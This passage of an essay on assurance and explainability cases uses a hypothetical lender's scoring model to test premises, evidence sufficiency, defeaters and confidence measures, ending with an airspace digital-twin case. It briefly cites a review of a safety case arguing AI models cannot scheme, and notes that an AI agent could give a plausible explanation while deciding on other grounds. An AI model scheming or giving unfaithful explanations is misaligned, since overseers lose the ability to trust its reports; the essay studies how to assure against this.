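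Her letter lists the three inputs and what each did to her score, and adds that an index below 0.6 would have been enough. The formula is as readable as before, and the letter is faithful to it. Applicants pass a test on the letter. The lender also has a good appeals service, where an officer can read an applicant's bank statements, set the index aside and approve the loan. P1 to P4 are all true. But the index was the reason for her refusal, and she has learned only its name and value. Nobody at the lender or the data company can tell her why it is 0.7.

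The lender's critics might reply that the index is part of the model, so P1 is false. That is a reasonable way to repair P1, but the claim as written doesn't require it. To make the repair, the lender would have to define "the model" in the context of its case and decide how far back to include the sources of its inputs, since every input has a source. The source of the recorded income isn't a concern, because the applicant can compare the figure with her payslip. This suggests a further property claim, that applicants can trace each input to something they can check. The original lender needs that claim too, at least for the debt ratio.

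The applicant may also accept her record but ask why a missed payment should count against her as much as earning 16,000 euros less. The lender may be unable to answer because the people who built the model left without recording their reasons. The goal then fails if the lender has promised normative as well as descriptive explainability, and checking the four premises would not have revealed the problem.

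### An explainable refusal without an interpretable model

Arguably, the goal can also be true when P1 is false. Suppose another lender uses a neural network whose behaviour no technique can make understandable, but only to approve people. Every other application goes to a loan officer, who doesn't see the network's output. She follows a one-page published policy that requires her to refuse anyone with two or more missed payments in the past six years. When she refuses applicants, she writes to them with the rule and the dates of the missed payments, so they know why she refused them and which dates to dispute if they are wrong.

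A serious objection to this example is that the network may have approved other people with two missed payments. The rule would then explain the officer's decision but not why this applicant was treated worse than those people. The example therefore works only if the network's approvals also follow the published policy. The lender can check a sample of approvals against the policy without understanding the network.

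P1 is therefore one way to reach the goal, but it isn't necessary. P2 is necessary only if it is changed to require that the letter be faithful to the officer's reasons. The case of the applicant who understands the formula but can't appeal showed that P4 isn't necessary on the ordinary meaning of "explainable". P3 comes closest to being part of the goal, although an explanation that the applicant understands only with a case worker's help might still count.

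The Alan Turing Institute doesn't claim that its patterns escape this problem. It describes an argument pattern as a scaffold and "not a checklist of jointly sufficient claims and supporting evidence". A team can change a claim that doesn't suit its context. For example, the institute's pattern for fairness in digital mental health includes user autonomy, which may not be achievable for someone with severe psychosis. The institute also expects a team to consult the people involved when completing the pattern. A template can leave open whether its claims are sufficient, but once the lender places P1 to P4 under its goal in a finished case, it asserts that they are enough. It can't then answer the applicant in the stability index example by saying that it followed a recognised pattern.

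### Whether the evidence is enough

The Turing Institute deliberately prescribes no particular evidence for its patterns. It thinks this would be too difficult without knowing the use, the type of model and the audience, and it wants developers and regulators to be free to choose as standards develop. It offers three questions instead:

- Is the evidence relevant to the claim directly above it?
- Is it sufficient to justify that claim?
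- Does the whole case have enough probative value to justify the top-level goal?

A certificate showing that the lender's reviewers completed a course isn't relevant to P3, which is about applicants. The trial with planted errors is relevant to P4, but it is sufficient only for the narrower claim about 40% of false entries. Probative value concerns the whole case, and a case can lack it even when the evidence for every premise is relevant and sufficient. For example, the lender with the stability index has good evidence for each premise but still hasn't justified its goal.

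These questions don't tell a reviewer how to measure support. A more definite test appears in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which assesses an argument that certain AI models are unable to scheme, or covertly pursue aims of their own. For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the evidence would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. As a formula, this is a likelihood ratio:

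likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Suppose the lender offers a survey in which 87% of applicants were satisfied with their letters. If a result that good has a probability of 0.9 when applicants understand their letters and 0.8 when they don't, the ratio is about 1.1, and a reader's confidence in P3 would rise from 50% to 53%. A good result on an error-spotting test might have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 9, which would raise the same reader's confidence from 50% to 90%. These numbers are invented, and the second probability is hard to estimate. But asking the lender to estimate it makes the lender consider how easily it could have got the same result if applicants didn't understand their letters.

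The reviewers of the DeepMind case gave their verdicts in words, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate confirmation that current models don't reliably show the behaviours the tests measured, but only weak confirmation of the stronger claim that the models lack the abilities that would matter in real use.

Reviewers can also assume that a record contains the necessary evidence just because the record exists. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, calls this the container fallacy and tests for it with 64 artificial records of actions by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using software tools. Only eight of the records contained everything needed to answer questions such as who acted, on whose authority and under which policy. A rule that accepted any record with a trace of the agent's steps wrongly accepted 48 of the 64 (75%). A rule that looked for a signed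 ledger entry wrongly accepted 32 (50%).

We can infer little about real organisations from those rates, because Solozobov removed the missing information on purpose and chose weak rules for comparison. Accepting every record would have been wrong in 87.5% of cases. A checklist of four kinds of document made no such mistakes, so the results aren't evidence against checklists in general. His own method, which judges each piece of information separately, also made none, but it classified only 56.25% of the individual pieces correctly. The loan case gives a clear example of the fallacy. A lender may log every appeal without recording which version of the letter the applicant received, so the log can't show whether the letter helped.

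### What critics say about assurance cases

Some critics blame the method more than particular cases. Charles Haddon-Cave led a review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* quotes his verdict that the Nimrod safety case was "riddled with errors", missed the key dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise. According to MIT's *risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the accident report found that safety cases had created a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Similarly, a lender could spend months documenting its appeals procedure even though nobody reads the appeals.

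The most prominent critic, MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, warns of confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias. An explainability case is just as prone to it. For example, a lender that writes its own comprehension test will naturally ask about what the letter says, but may not think to ask what it leaves out.

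In 2021, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins sorted the objections to safety cases into those that deserve an answer and those that rest on false premises. They reject the complaint that engineers only produce safety cases at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They also note that proponents have made many claims about the benefits of safety cases, and that many of the doubts about whether they are worth their substantial cost are anecdotal.

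One reply to the charge of bias is to make the search for defeaters part of the method. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a systematic search, and *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how authors do this by writing counterclaims and whole counter-cases. An author must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a residual doubt. Until then, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it up to the goal. The dialectic extension of Goal Structuring Notation similarly lets people add a counter-argument to a diagram, attach it to a claim, a piece of evidence or the link between them, and mark what the counter-argument defeats.

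Not everyone applies such a strict rule. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters to its own safety case and treats the open ones as signs of where the case needs more work. It marks one open defeater, that employees may change their behaviour unpredictably as they keep using AI agents, as one that better evidence can't resolve. Publishing such a table is good practice because it lets readers see which doubts were considered. But the people who write a case also decide which doubts to accept. A lender could reasonably accept the doubt that volunteers read letters more carefully than real applicants do. If its software prevents reviewers from reversing a refusal, however, P4 is false, even if the lender calls the problem a residual doubt.

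Authors also need a way to find defeaters they haven't thought of. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) builds ethics cases on user requirements, evidence, and validation by experts or regulators, and applies the approach to an AI system that shortlists job applicants. It uses System Theoretic Process Analysis, Leveson's hazard analysis method, to search for problems. The method starts from unacceptable losses and works back to the actions that could cause them. For the lender, one loss is that an applicant goes without a loan she should have had. The hazard is a false entry in her record, and the unsafe action is to refuse her before anyone has checked the entry. The remedy is to check the inputs before deciding, which none of the four premises requires.

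An independent reviewer has less reason than the lender to overlook a defeater, as the verdict of weak confirmation in the DeepMind review suggests. But the reviewer has to be free to report one, and there has to be someone who will act on the report. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists dependence on the regulatory culture among the standard criticisms of assurance cases. Leveson (2016), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, notes that certification schemes differ greatly in how they reach decisions and what evidence they require. An applicant therefore can't tell how closely anyone inspected the system just from knowing that the lender's case was reviewed.

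The people affected can find gaps that engineers and auditors miss. When the Turing Institute developed its mental health pattern, participants who had used such technologies asked about money, and the pattern now recommends a statement of funding sources and conflicts of interest. Analysing a model would probably not have led anyone to that claim. In *Fair by design* (2024), Kaas, Burr and colleagues apply the institute's method to a system that predicts high blood pressure in people with diabetes. They want patients and clinicians involved before anyone collects data, and they want any specialist step from evidence to claim written so that a lay reader can follow and challenge it. In the loan case, an applicant reviewing the draft might well have been the first to ask where the stability index came from, though her question would help only if the lender had to answer it.

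### Confidence and change

A reader may still be unsure how much confidence to place in a case that has survived all this criticism. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one proposal, a "Baconian probability" written x|y, where y is the number of defeaters people have identified and x is the number they have resolved. A lender that has resolved nine out of ten defeaters would report 9|10, even if the unresolved one is that its reviewers can't change a decision. If a diligent auditor then found five more, the figure would fall to 9|15, although the lender would know its case better than before.

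Other methods assign probabilities to the claims and combine them. If a reader is 90% confident in each of the lender's four premises and treats them as independent, she can be about 66% confident that all four are true. That figure leaves out the chance that the premises are true and the goal is false. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* finds little evidence that any such technique would give trustworthy results in practice, and notes that proponents usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment. Until somebody does the experiments, a list of unresolved doubts will be more useful to a reader than a percentage.

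A case can also be sound when the lender finishes it and wrong a month later. If retraining changes the weight on missed payments from −0.8 to −0.6, the income the applicant needs falls from 68 to 60, and a letter template that still gives 68 is no longer faithful. The lender at least knows when it retrains its own model. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that many organisations can't freeze the systems they have assured, because they depend on language models that suppliers may change without notice. They propose tying claims to live measurements. A lender that used such a model to read bank statements could run the same 200 statements through it every day, and suspend automatic refusals if the extracted figures changed.

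### A published case that reaches evidence

No published explainability case seems to develop its argument all the way to actual evidence. The patterns stop at claims, and the teaching examples list kinds of evidence without giving results. The closest example is an unfinished case for a different goal, built with the Turing Institute's method.

Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, describe a digital twin of UK airspace, which researchers use to train and test AI agents for air traffic control. Their goal claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. The argument for this claim has four strategies, which cover the data, the virtual airspace, the prediction of flight paths and the connection to AI agents, and 11 main property claims. They present results for two of the more specific claims, and say they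 don't yet claim to have assured the twin.

One of these claims is that the language model GPT-5 creates the training scenario a user asks for. The researchers varied the number of aircraft, the routes and the duration, averaged the results over ten artificial sectors, and required a perfect score. GPT-5 achieved this after software pointed out its errors and let it try again. The test has a clear pass mark but covers only a fixed set of prompts. For more complicated requests, the researchers plan to have air traffic controllers judge the scenarios.

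The other claim is that the twin reproduces how descending Boeing 737-800s vary in speed, rate of descent and time taken. The researchers compared simulated descents with real ones held out of the training data. One measure, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, ranged from 0.145 to 0.159, where 0 would be a perfect match. But they set no threshold for a close enough match, and for the time being relied on whether the distributions looked similar and whether their own model was improving. The results therefore show how far the simulation is from reality but don't establish the goal's claim that it is close enough.

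Keane and colleagues also doubt whether anyone can assure the twin separately from the agents that use it, because new behaviour might emerge when the two interact. The lender's case has a similar weakness, because a letter and an appeals service that are each good separately can still fail when an applicant has to use them together.

The last of the 11 claims is that the AI agents can explain their plans accurately and in enough detail. The display would show an agent's planned route for an aircraft and circle the other aircraft that influenced its decision, and experts would judge whether those were the relevant ones. The researchers report no results for this claim. On its own, the proposed test would not show that the explanations are accurate, because an agent could circle the aircraft that a controller would expect but have decided on other grounds. The researchers could easily run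 a better test in a simulator by moving a circled aircraft out of the way, running the agent again, and checking whether its instruction changes.
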